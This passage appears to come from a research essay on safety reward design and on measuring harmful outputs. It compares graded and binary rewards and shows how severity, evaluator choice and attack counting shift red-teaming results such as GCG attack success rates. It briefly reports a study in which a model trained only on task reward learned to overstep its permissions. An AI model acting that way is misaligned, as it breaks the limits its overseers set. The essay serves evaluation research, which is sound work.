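People then judged responses to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated safety from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe), and Yuan and colleagues counted ratings of 2 or 3 as safe:

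| Comparison | Share rated safe | Change in responses rated 0 | Share of comparisons in which each was more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training → safe-completion training | 0.87 → 0.90 | −33% | 0.30 and 0.53 |
| o3 → GPT-5 | 0.85 → 0.90 | −50% | 0.32 and 0.56 |

Turning the ratings into binary labels hides part of the improvement, because clearly unsafe responses fell by a larger proportion than unsafe responses overall. In the matched experiment, the share rated unsafe fell from 0.13 to 0.10, or by about 23%, while clearly unsafe responses fell by a third. In the comparison of o3 with GPT-5, unsafe responses fell by about 33% and clearly unsafe ones by about half.

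Yuan and colleagues also had a model grade the harm of unsafe responses to 620 prompts related to biological risk. Moderate or high harm made up 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses, but 14.7% of GPT-5's (11.0% moderate and 3.7% high). GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe responses overall, so an increase in mild violations can't explain its lower share. Its rate of moderately or highly harmful responses to these prompts must have been more than 65% lower than o3's.

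These results are good evidence for safe-completion training as a whole, but they don't isolate the effect of grading severity. The response modes, the helpfulness reward and the graded penalty all changed together. OpenAI also changed the test in its illegal activity policy from what the user was requesting to whether the response would make a harmful act materially easier. Teaching a model to give general information could make its failures milder even with a binary penalty. To isolate the effect of grading, OpenAI would have to round *s* to 0 or 1 and keep the rest of the method the same.

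### Making only the safety reward binary

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment. Their judge was Jev, a commercial model that returns the probability that a response is harmful. They trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO, varying only the reward for responses to harmful prompts. One version received 1 minus the probability of harm, and the other received 1 if that probability was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

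The first reward would give 0.55 to a response with a harm probability of 0.45 and 0.98 to one with a harm probability of 0.02, while the second would give both responses 1. Both versions were also penalised for refusing harmless and borderline prompts.

The table gives results for two training runs per reward. HarmBench and StrongREJECT measure how often or how fully a model complies with harmful requests, so lower is better. OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and AlpacaEval compares the quality of answers with those of the original model:

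| Reward for harmful prompts | HarmBench attack success | StrongREJECT score | OR-Bench-Hard refusals | AlpacaEval wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 28.7% | 0.018 | 28.7% | – |
| Jev's probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 0.009, 0.013 | 25.6%, 15.7% | 22.7%, 34.1% |
| Jev's probability, cut at 0.5 | 16.3%, 16.7% | 0.021, 0.022 | 9.0%, 24.0% | 27.5%, 33.9% |
| Yes-or-no verdict from GPT-4o mini | 6.0%, 7.7% | 0.029, 0.027 | 29.7%, 31.5% | 25.3%, 33.1% |
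| Jev's probability, plus helpfulness on other prompts | 1.7%, 3.3% | 0.004, 0.006 | 42.8%, 22.9% | 59.4%, 53.2% |

The continuous reward did better than its binary version on HarmBench, but one of its two runs was only slightly ahead. A binary verdict from GPT-4o mini gave lower attack success on average than Jev's probability, though it did worse on StrongREJECT. On a second chatbot, Qwen2.5-7B, the probability was clearly better on HarmBench, with attack success of about 5%, compared with 17% and 20% for the GPT-4o mini verdict. These results favour the continuous score, but two runs per reward are too few to be conclusive.

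Unlike in Qwen's experiment, the binary rewards didn't lead to blanket refusals, probably because training also included harmless prompts and penalised refusing them. That penalty did little to improve the quality of the answers, since an unhelpful answer got the same reward as a good one. All the versions trained without a helpfulness reward lost to the original model on AlpacaEval.

Lee and colleagues found a clearer difference between the continuous and binary rewards in the errors that remained. They counted responses that Jev had passed with at least 93% confidence but Qwen3Guard labelled unsafe. These fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful prompts in the main run with the continuous reward, but rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs with the binary reward. Attack success on HarmBench still fell in both binary runs, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark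 would have missed the problem.

The increase was largest for medical and mental health prompts, at 5.2 and 6.7 points, compared with about 1 point for the rest. However, a second reference model showed no significant change on the health prompts. Human reviewers checked only runs with the continuous reward. Of the responses that Qwen3Guard had flagged but Jev had confidently passed, they judged only 13% harmful. The binary version probably made these errors more common, but there could be far fewer of them than Qwen3Guard's labels suggest.

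A continuous reward gives GRPO more to learn from. With a binary reward, all eight responses to a harmful prompt received the same reward in 92% of groups, so the model learned nothing from them. With a continuous reward, the share was 70–75%. A score can break these ties without measuring severity, and Jev's score doesn't measure it. If a judge gave the playground insult a 0.99 probability of harm and "Tomorrow they'll all be sorry" a probability of 0.60, their rewards would be 0.01 and 0.40, which would penalise the insult more. Lee and colleagues did not test rewards with three or five severity levels.

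*ShieldVLA* (2026), a robotics paper, compares a graded safety cost, which reflects how dangerous the robot's situation is, with a binary one that records only whether the robot collided with something. The rest of the safety system stayed the same. In one navigation test, the graded version was better on both safety and task success. In general, though, it completed many more tasks but had a higher safety cost, a tradeoff made possible by penalizing violations by degree.

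### A reward model trained on strictness

Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, argue that ordinary guard models make poor reward models because their scores cluster near 0 and 1. Their model takes a written safety policy as input and returns a graded reward. To teach it how bad a violation is without new human labels, they had a language model write stricter and more lenient versions of the same rule. The reward model then learned from pairs in which the same response appears under both versions. A response that breaks even a lenient rule is presumably worse than one that breaks only a strict rule.

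They used this reward model to train Mistral-7B for five settings, including a film production company and a language-learning service, and compared it with two other sources of safety scores. In each case they multiplied the safety score by the same helpfulness score, as OpenAI does. These are the averages for their online training method, calculated from the published results:

| Source of the safety score | Safety | Helpfulness | Combined score |
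|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.73 | 4.44 | 3.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.90 | 3.61 | 3.28 |
| Configurable reward model | 0.81 | 4.80 | 3.87 |

The configurable model beats Llama Guard 3 on both safety and helpfulness, but the Llama Guard figures for two of the settings are identical to three decimal places, which looks like a copying error. Training with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the judge produced the safest but least helpful chatbot.

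Severity is only one possible reason for the lead over Llama Guard 3. The configurable model was also much better at applying these policies, with an F1 of 0.95 on responses from the same benchmark, compared with 0.84 for Llama Guard 3. When Jiang and colleagues retrained the configurable model without the strictness pairs, it became worse at ranking and calibration, but they didn't use that version to train a chatbot.

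### Recovering degree from comparisons

Safe RLHF recovers some information about degree without severity levels. Dai and colleagues combine its safe/unsafe labels and its rankings of paired answers to train a cost model, which gives each answer a harm score *C*. The loss for a pair of answers is

loss = −log σ(*C*_worse − *C*_better) − log σ(*s*_worse × *C*_worse) − log σ(*s*_better × *C*_better)

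where *s* is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term trains the model to give the more harmful answer a higher cost. The other two use the binary labels to push unsafe answers above zero and safe answers below it.

Suppose both answers are unsafe and each has a cost of 2. The comparison term is 0.69 and the binary terms add up to 0.25, for a total of 0.95 (allowing for rounding). If the costs change to 3 for the worse answer and 1 for the other, the comparison term falls to 0.13 and the binary terms rise to 0.36, for a total of 0.49. The binary terms alone would favour equal costs, so only the comparison term separates the two answers.

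The cost scale measures how much annotators agree more than how harmful an answer is. A cost difference of 2 between two answers means that annotators should pick the same one as worse in about σ(2) = 88% of comparisons. They might agree as often that one insult is ruder than another as they do that bomb instructions are worse than an insult, and both pairs would then have similar cost differences. Annotators also compare only answers to the same prompt, so only the zero point and the model's ability to generalise connect costs across prompts.

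During reinforcement learning, the chatbot maximises helpfulness while keeping its average cost below a limit. The method subtracts cost from the reward with a weight that rises when the average is too high and falls when it is low enough. Dai and colleagues first applied the constraint to every response, but switched to an average because it is too hard to guarantee that every response is safe. The average lets very safe answers offset a harmful one. Nine refusals with a cost of −1 and one dangerous answer with a cost of 8 have an average of −0.1, which would meet a limit of zero.

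Dai and colleagues trained an early chatbot, Alpaca-7B, for three rounds, and the share of harmful responses on their test prompts fell from 53% to 2.5%. To test the cost model's design, they replaced it with the raw score of a safe/unsafe classifier, and training improved harmlessness much less. This is direct evidence that the comparisons used to train the cost model add something useful to binary labels, although it comes from a weak 2023 model, with GPT-4 as the judge.

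### Severity labels that don't reach the reward

Datasets with severity levels don't necessarily lead to graded rewards. In PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues used a language model to write prompts whose harm ranged from minor to severe, and they trained their moderation model on the severity labels. For reinforcement learning, however, they used Safe RLHF's method, in which every unsafe answer gets the same label, +1.

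The cost model still seems to have learned something about how harmful an answer is. Answers that people graded as less safe tended to have higher costs, and a cost of zero fell between the grades that the team counted as safe and unsafe. Comparisons may therefore be a reasonable substitute for severity labels when a team needs only a rough ranking by severity.

*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen et al., 2025) extended the method to models that accept images. Annotators focused on different parts of an image and gave inconsistent safety labels, so the researchers introduced finer labels. Their safety scale runs from −3 to 3. More negative scores indicate greater harm, 0 and 1 are for basic refusals, and 2 and 3 are for responses with stronger warnings and guidance. The scale distinguishes a bare refusal from a useful one, which a binary label can't do. The researchers also labelled unsafe content as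 minor, moderate or severe.

Here too, the cost model uses only a binary sign and comparisons. With 30,000 preference pairs, it separated safe from unsafe answers with 90% accuracy and picked the more harmful of two answers with 80% accuracy. The severity labels went into a separate guard model, where they appear to have helped:

| Guard | Accuracy | Recall | Safe items flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
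| Trained on binary labels | 78% | 93% | 47% | 0.84 |
| Trained on severity levels | 85% | 87% | 20% | 0.88 |

In BingoGuard, by contrast, learning severity made almost no difference to binary detection. The binary guard in *Safe RLHF-V* was much weaker, flagging nearly half of all safe items, so it had more room to improve. The guard trained on severity levels also missed more harmful items.

Both teams could have used their severity labels in the cost model with a small change, subtracting a margin inside the comparison term. The margin would require a larger difference in cost between a minor and a severe violation than between two minor ones. This would add information about how much worse one response is than another, which comparisons lack.

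### Rewards in recent systems

Developers in 2026 usually combine safety with some measure of usefulness, but they differ in how finely they score violations. *SAVeR²* (2026) adds up separate scores, including non-maliciousness, consistency and usefulness. Equal weights on those three worked best, and giving one four times the weight of the others made training unstable. *TherapyGym* (2026), which trains therapy chatbots, uses the same penalty for four kinds of safety violation. Removing the penalty raised the violation rate from 0.13 to 0.43, but increasing the penalty from 0.1 to 0.2 often destabilised training.

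*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) assigns a penalty of 1.5 for failing to ask a critical question, 2 for inventing information, and 3 for recommending something medically unsafe for the patient. Each failure is still a yes-or-no flag, so the penalty depends on the category and not on how bad the particular response is. Only the largest penalty in each of two groups of failures applies, to avoid penalising related errors twice. Within a group, a response with three failures can therefore receive the same penalty as a response with one.

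Developers can also reduce over-refusal without improving the reward. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), increasing the size of the model used for safety training from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters nearly halved over-refusal with the same data and training method, but performance on harmful requests fell by about 3%. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reports that training models to reason about a user's intent only partly solves the problem.

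OpenAI seems to have kept its general approach after GPT-5. Its *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes the safety measures for GPT-5.2 as largely the same. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at responding safely to unsafe requests and at avoiding needless refusals. Refusals remain a goal for some categories. On a set of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for Sol. A refusal rate makes sense there if every request in the set asks for help that the policy forbids.

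A binary penalty can also work well when a rule is clear and a program can check whether the model broke it. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), models carry out tasks with limited permissions, and any violation deducts a fixed amount from the task reward. The original model completed the task within its permissions in 72.9% of attempts. Training on the task reward alone lowered this to 25.0% because the model learned to overstep its permissions. Adding the binary penalty raised it to 91.7%. Every task could be completed without breaking the rules, so the model never had to choose between a useless refusal and a slight violation.

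## What a single unsafe rate hides when models are compared

Developers usually compare trained models by their unsafe rates, or by attack success rates when the prompts are adversarial. Each failure counts equally in both rates, so ten rude jokes raise them as much as ten sets of bomb-making instructions.

### When severity reverses the order

Suppose two models each answer the same 1,000 prompts:

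| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Low, medium and high-severity responses | 50, 10, 0 | 25, 5, 10 |
| Unsafe rate | 6% | 4% |
| Total harm if the levels count as 1, 2 and 3 | 70 | 65 |
| Total harm if the levels count as 1, 10 and 100 | 150 | 1,075 |
| Average level of the unsafe responses | 1.17 | 1.63 |

Model B has a lower unsafe rate than Model A, and it also does less harm if low, medium and high severity count as 1, 2 and 3. With the steeper weights, it does about seven times as much harm as Model A. If low and medium stay at 1 and 2, Model B does more harm than Model A once a high-severity response counts for more than 3.5.

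If one model has no more responses than the other at or above each severity level, it does no more harm under any weights that rise with severity. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance, and *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) uses tests based on it to compare models on toxicity. In the example, Model A has 60 responses at low or above, 10 at medium or above and none at high, while Model B has 40, 15 and 10. Neither model dominates, so the ranking depends on how much worse a severe response is than a mild one.

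Similar reversals occur with real models. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 3,801 harmful requests that combine an image with text. Qwen3VL-235B gave harmful responses to 11.31% of them and Claude 4 Sonnet, with reasoning switched on, to 11.87%. That gap is about 21 responses and could easily be chance. But Qwen's harmful responses were more severe on average, at 60.6 out of 100 compared with 47.8 for Claude. Multiplying the rate by the average severity gives 6.9 for Qwen and 5.7 for Claude, which ranks Claude as safer.

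If the weights rise linearly with severity, Qwen scores as safer only when the worst response counts less than about 1.4 times as much as the mildest. Weights that rise faster than linearly could favour either model, because the averages don't show how many responses were extreme. Across all 17 models, the harmful rate and the average severity had a rank correlation of 0.70, so the two measures usually gave the same order when two models were compared.

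*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) applies a severity scale to AI agents that use tools. With a filter on the tools, the attack success rate fell to zero, but one episode (2%) still reached level 4. One episode is little evidence about the filter, but it shows that a serious action can occur even when the attack success rate is zero. Without the filter, 62% of GPT-4o mini's episodes reached level 4 or above, but its attack success rate was 48%. For the other three models, the severity scale added no information because every episode was at level 0.

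### What counts as a successful attack

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output. Of these, 66 report an attack success rate, but only five develop their own definition of harm and 23 give none.

In the same study, the team ran eight evaluators on one set of responses. Two older chatbots, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each answered 520 harmful requests under each of two attacks, GCG and refusal-direction ablation. The first author labelled the 1,040 GCG responses by hand.

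One evaluator, a GPT-4o judge, rated harm from 1 to 5. For the same ratings of the GCG responses, counting 3 or more as a success gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5, as some papers do, gave 1.3%.

The human labels also gave 4.6%, or 48 successes, but the judge missed 16 of those 48 and counted 16 others instead. An evaluator can therefore match the human rate while missing a third of the responses that humans labeled harmful.

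A second GPT-4o judge used scores from 0 to 10, and its rate stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% whatever the cutoff. Its scores clustered at 0 and 10, which makes this stability less reassuring. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) describes the same pattern in political science, where language models asked for numerical ratings mostly give a few values and leave much of the scale unused.

*Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) uses a third convention with a much lower cut point. It counts any rating above 1 on a 1–5 scale as a successful attack, so even a "mildly harmful" response counts. The study collected 52,272 human ratings of responses to 363 adversarial scenarios in English and Mexican Spanish. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate (11.3%), followed by GPT-5 (14.7%), Qwen Omni (33.4%) and Pixtral Large (41.2%).

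A cumulative ordinal model fitted to the full ratings ranked the four models overall in the same order as the binary unsafe rate. But the results differed by language, with Pixtral much more vulnerable than Qwen Omni in English (about 50% against 31%) and slightly less vulnerable in Spanish (32% against 36%).

### Evaluators that disagree about the same responses

The evaluators in the study by Wan and colleagues also disagreed about which model was more vulnerable. The table gives attack success rates for GCG, and each evaluator's errors against the human labels across both models:

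| Evaluator | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Successes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| Search for refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 |
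| GPT-4o, 0–10 scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

Llama-2 is more vulnerable than Llama-3 according to the HarmBench classifier, but less vulnerable according to OpenAI Moderation. The human labels show little difference between the two models, and the other six evaluators put them within a point of each other. Only the OpenAI Moderation gap remains statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

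The two gaps have different causes. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama-3's 26 human-labelled successes, and 14 of those 16 were responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 34 Llama-3 responses, 32 of which were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. It also missed 35 successes across both models, including 23 about misinformation, for which it has no category. Results by category would have made both problems much easier to spot.

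A single annotator produced the human labels, so they are a reference point rather than the truth. The annotator's guideline also set different thresholds for different harms, and another annotator could reasonably have chosen others. For weapons or hacking, a response counted as harmful if it offered steps, even steps that wouldn't work. Fake news counted only if it could plausibly cause harm, which excluded obvious jokes.

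Large differences are less sensitive to the choice of evaluator. Refusal-direction ablation had a success rate 58 to 91 percentage points higher than GCG's under all eight evaluators.

Even an evaluator with the right definition can create a false gap between models. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show that the expected measured rate is

measured rate = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

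In their example, two models both have a true rate of 0.5, and a judge is right about 80% of each model's responses, but the measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60. These figures imply that the judge has a recall of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 0.16 on the first model, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. Checking the judge's overall accuracy on each model wouldn't reveal this difference.

The number of attempts also affects the rate. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for GCG. The new attack had 392 chances per request, while GCG had one final response. If a single response has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time.

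### Comparing the response with its prompt

An unsafe rate also doesn't reflect what the user asked for. A model that adds gruesome detail when answering a harmless history question has a different problem from one that complies with a request for gruesome detail. Hu and colleagues therefore graded prompts and responses separately on the same 0–3 severity scale and compared the highest score in each.

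The response was less severe than the prompt in 61% of the 1,250 interactions, equally severe in 36% and more severe in 3%. Most of the 447 equally severe cases were harmless prompts with harmless responses (364). Of the 854 harmful prompts, 763 received a less severe response, 83 an equally severe one and eight a more severe one.

Sexual content was the category most likely to persist from prompt to response. When a prompt contained harmful sexual content, the response did too in 24.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% for self-harm, 8.3% for violence and 7.3% for hate. In most cases where sexual content persisted, its severity level stayed the same.

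An increase in severity from prompt to response can mean different things under different rubrics. In one of the eight cases above, a user described an interest in bondage equipment and GPT-5.1 replied with detailed safety advice. Annotators rated the prompt medium severity and the response high, because the rubric for sexual content measures how detailed the content is. They might have rated the advice much lower under a rubric based on consequences.

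Annotators wrote the prompts to cover every category and severity level, so the percentages don't estimate how often harm occurs in ordinary use. They also don't support a direct comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-5.1, because the two models answered different prompts. The sexual prompts may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as how direct the requests for harmful content were.

In a second test, Hu and colleagues gave the same 600 public prompts to six models and used GPT-5 as the grader. Harm again persisted most often in sexual content, at 27.1%. Two of the models had similar overall rates but different weaknesses:

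| | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses to all prompts | 15.5% | 14.3% |
| Harmful responses to harmful prompts | 17.2% | 20.0% |
| Harmful responses to safe prompts | 14.0% | 9.2% |

DeepSeek handled harmful prompts slightly better and safe prompts worse. This comparison is tentative because the GPT-5 grader had wrongly flagged many of the human-labelled responses, especially for violence.

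### Explicit criteria in DiagSafe

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Labels*, take a different approach to unreliable evaluators. Their benchmark, DiagSafe, has 3,489 prompts, each with its own rubric for the judge. Each rubric lists an average of 4.5 specific harms that a response might contain, along with exemptions such as refusals and general explanations.

Three experts labelled 236 responses without seeing the rubrics. The table shows how often three language models agreed with the experts' majority verdict under different instructions:

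| Judge | Generic prompt | Criteria for the harm category | Criteria for the specific prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy3 | 87.3% | 86.9% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.2% | 84.7% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.5% | 82.6% | 89.4% |

Hy3 also wrote the rubrics, but the other two judges improved too, by 5 and 9 points over the generic prompt. Criteria for the whole category made little difference. Judges seem to benefit more from guidance on how a rule applies to a particular request than from the rule itself.

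Despite the paper's title, DiagSafe's main safety metric is binary. A response is unsafe if it triggers at least one rubric item and no exemption applies. The higher agreement therefore comes from explicit criteria, and the experiment provides no evidence about grading severity.

One of its prompts asks for a warm, humorous account of inhaling gas from whipped-cream canisters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro described the sensation with too little warning, which triggered two items. MiniMax-M3 triggered four because it also explained how to produce the gas and where to get it. The unsafe rate counts each as one unsafe response. The number of items doesn't measure severity either, since one item can be much worse than another.

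A breakdown by category is more informative than a single overall rate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and MiniMax-M3 had similar overall unsafe rates, between 18.6% and 20.9%, but their rates on radiological and nuclear prompts ranged from 11.6% to 26.0%. Rates also differed by category within the same model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave unsafe responses to 20.1% of prompts about suicide and self-harm, but to 13.7% of those about weapons of mass destruction and explosives.

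That range is the widest among 34 subcategories, so it is probably due in part to chance. Radiological and nuclear risk is one of the benchmark's 84 labels. If prompts were spread evenly over the labels, it would have about 42 prompts, and the two rates would correspond to roughly 5 and 11 unsafe responses.

The mix of prompts can also determine which model looks safer. DiagSafe has a main set of harmful requests and jailbreaks, and a second set that embeds harmful requests in complex tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had unsafe rates of 5.8% on the main set and 47.5% on the second. GLM-5.3, which reasoned before answering, had rates of 9.5% and 20.9%. The second set makes up 31% of the benchmark, so GLM-5.3 has the lower overall rate, 13.1% against 18.5%. If the second set made up less than about 12%, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would have the lower overall rate.

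### Problems with average severity

Comparing models by average severity instead of the unsafe rate can also be misleading. *MME-Safety* averages severity over harmful responses only. Suppose a model gives 10 harmful responses, all with a severity of 8 out of 10. If a new version gives the same 10 plus 30 more with a severity of 2, the average falls from 8 to 3.5, although the new version is clearly worse.

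Shi and colleagues include severity in their overall score by multiplying average severity by the harmful rate, and they weight the result equally with relevance and refusals. Claude 4 Sonnet leads Qwen3VL-235B by 1.1 points on this score, but only about 0.4 points of that lead come from doing less harm.

A plain average also assumes that the steps between severity levels are equal. On a 10-point scale, five responses with a severity of 2 count as much as one with a severity of 10. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026), a paper on human–computer interaction, describes a long dispute about averaging scales that combine several questions, but finds much broader agreement that researchers shouldn't treat the steps of a single ordinal rating, such as a severity level, as equal.

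*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that averaging ordinal scores can reverse an estimated effect, and that collecting more data doesn't correct the error. It recommends the many-facet Rasch model, which for severity ratings can take this form:

log [P(level *k*) / P(level *k* − 1)] = θ − δ − α − τ_*k*

Here θ is the model's tendency to give harmful responses, δ is how hard it is to get a harmful response to the prompt, and α is the judge's reluctance to give high ratings. Each step has its own τ_*k*, so the steps needn't be equal. The formula also separates the judge's strictness from the model's harmfulness, provided the judges' ratings overlap enough to compare the judges.

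The Rasch model still gives each language model a single number, θ. A higher θ makes every higher level more likely, so θ can't represent the difference between Model A, which has more mild failures, and Model B, which has more severe ones. The Rasch model also estimates only how likely each level is, so how much worse one level is than another remains a value judgement.

The severity scores behind an average usually come from a language model. In *MME-Safety*, GPT-4o scores each harmful response from 0 to 10. *MME-Safety* converted these scores into comparisons of which response was more harmful, then checked the comparisons against 35 people and found 92% agreement. This supports GPT-4o's ordering of responses but doesn't test the distances between scores, which also affect an average.

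*Rating the Raters* (2026) reports that language models and people ranked hate speech similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between their scores across 5,990 comments. But graders differed in how severely they scored, and across 34 models this severity was moderately correlated with general capability (0.52). Switching a benchmark to a newer grader could therefore change a model's average severity score even if its responses stay the same.

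### What to include in a report

For each harm category, a useful report gives the number of responses tested and the number at each severity level. Readers can then apply their own severity thresholds and weights. OpenAI's comparison of o3 and GPT-5 on biological risk was informative partly because it divided the unsafe responses by level of harm. If a benchmark has only binary labels, its authors can still report rates by category and state the lowest severity that counts as unsafe.

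The report should also identify the evaluator, including its model version, full prompt and any score cutoff. Wan and colleagues recommend checking the evaluator against a small human-labelled sample and, where possible, repeating the comparison with a second evaluator. Chouldechova and colleagues also recommend reporting the evaluator's errors separately for each model compared.

The counts need uncertainty estimates, especially at the highest severity level. Model A had no high-severity responses in 1,000, but its true rate could be as high as about 3 in 1,000. Even at that rate, with weights of 1, 10 and 100, its expected total harm would be about 450, compared with Model B's 1,075.

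Knowing the harm categories could change that choice. If all ten of Model B's high-severity responses concerned weapons, and an operator had a separate filter that reliably blocked such responses, Model B's remaining total would be 75, half of Model A's 150.
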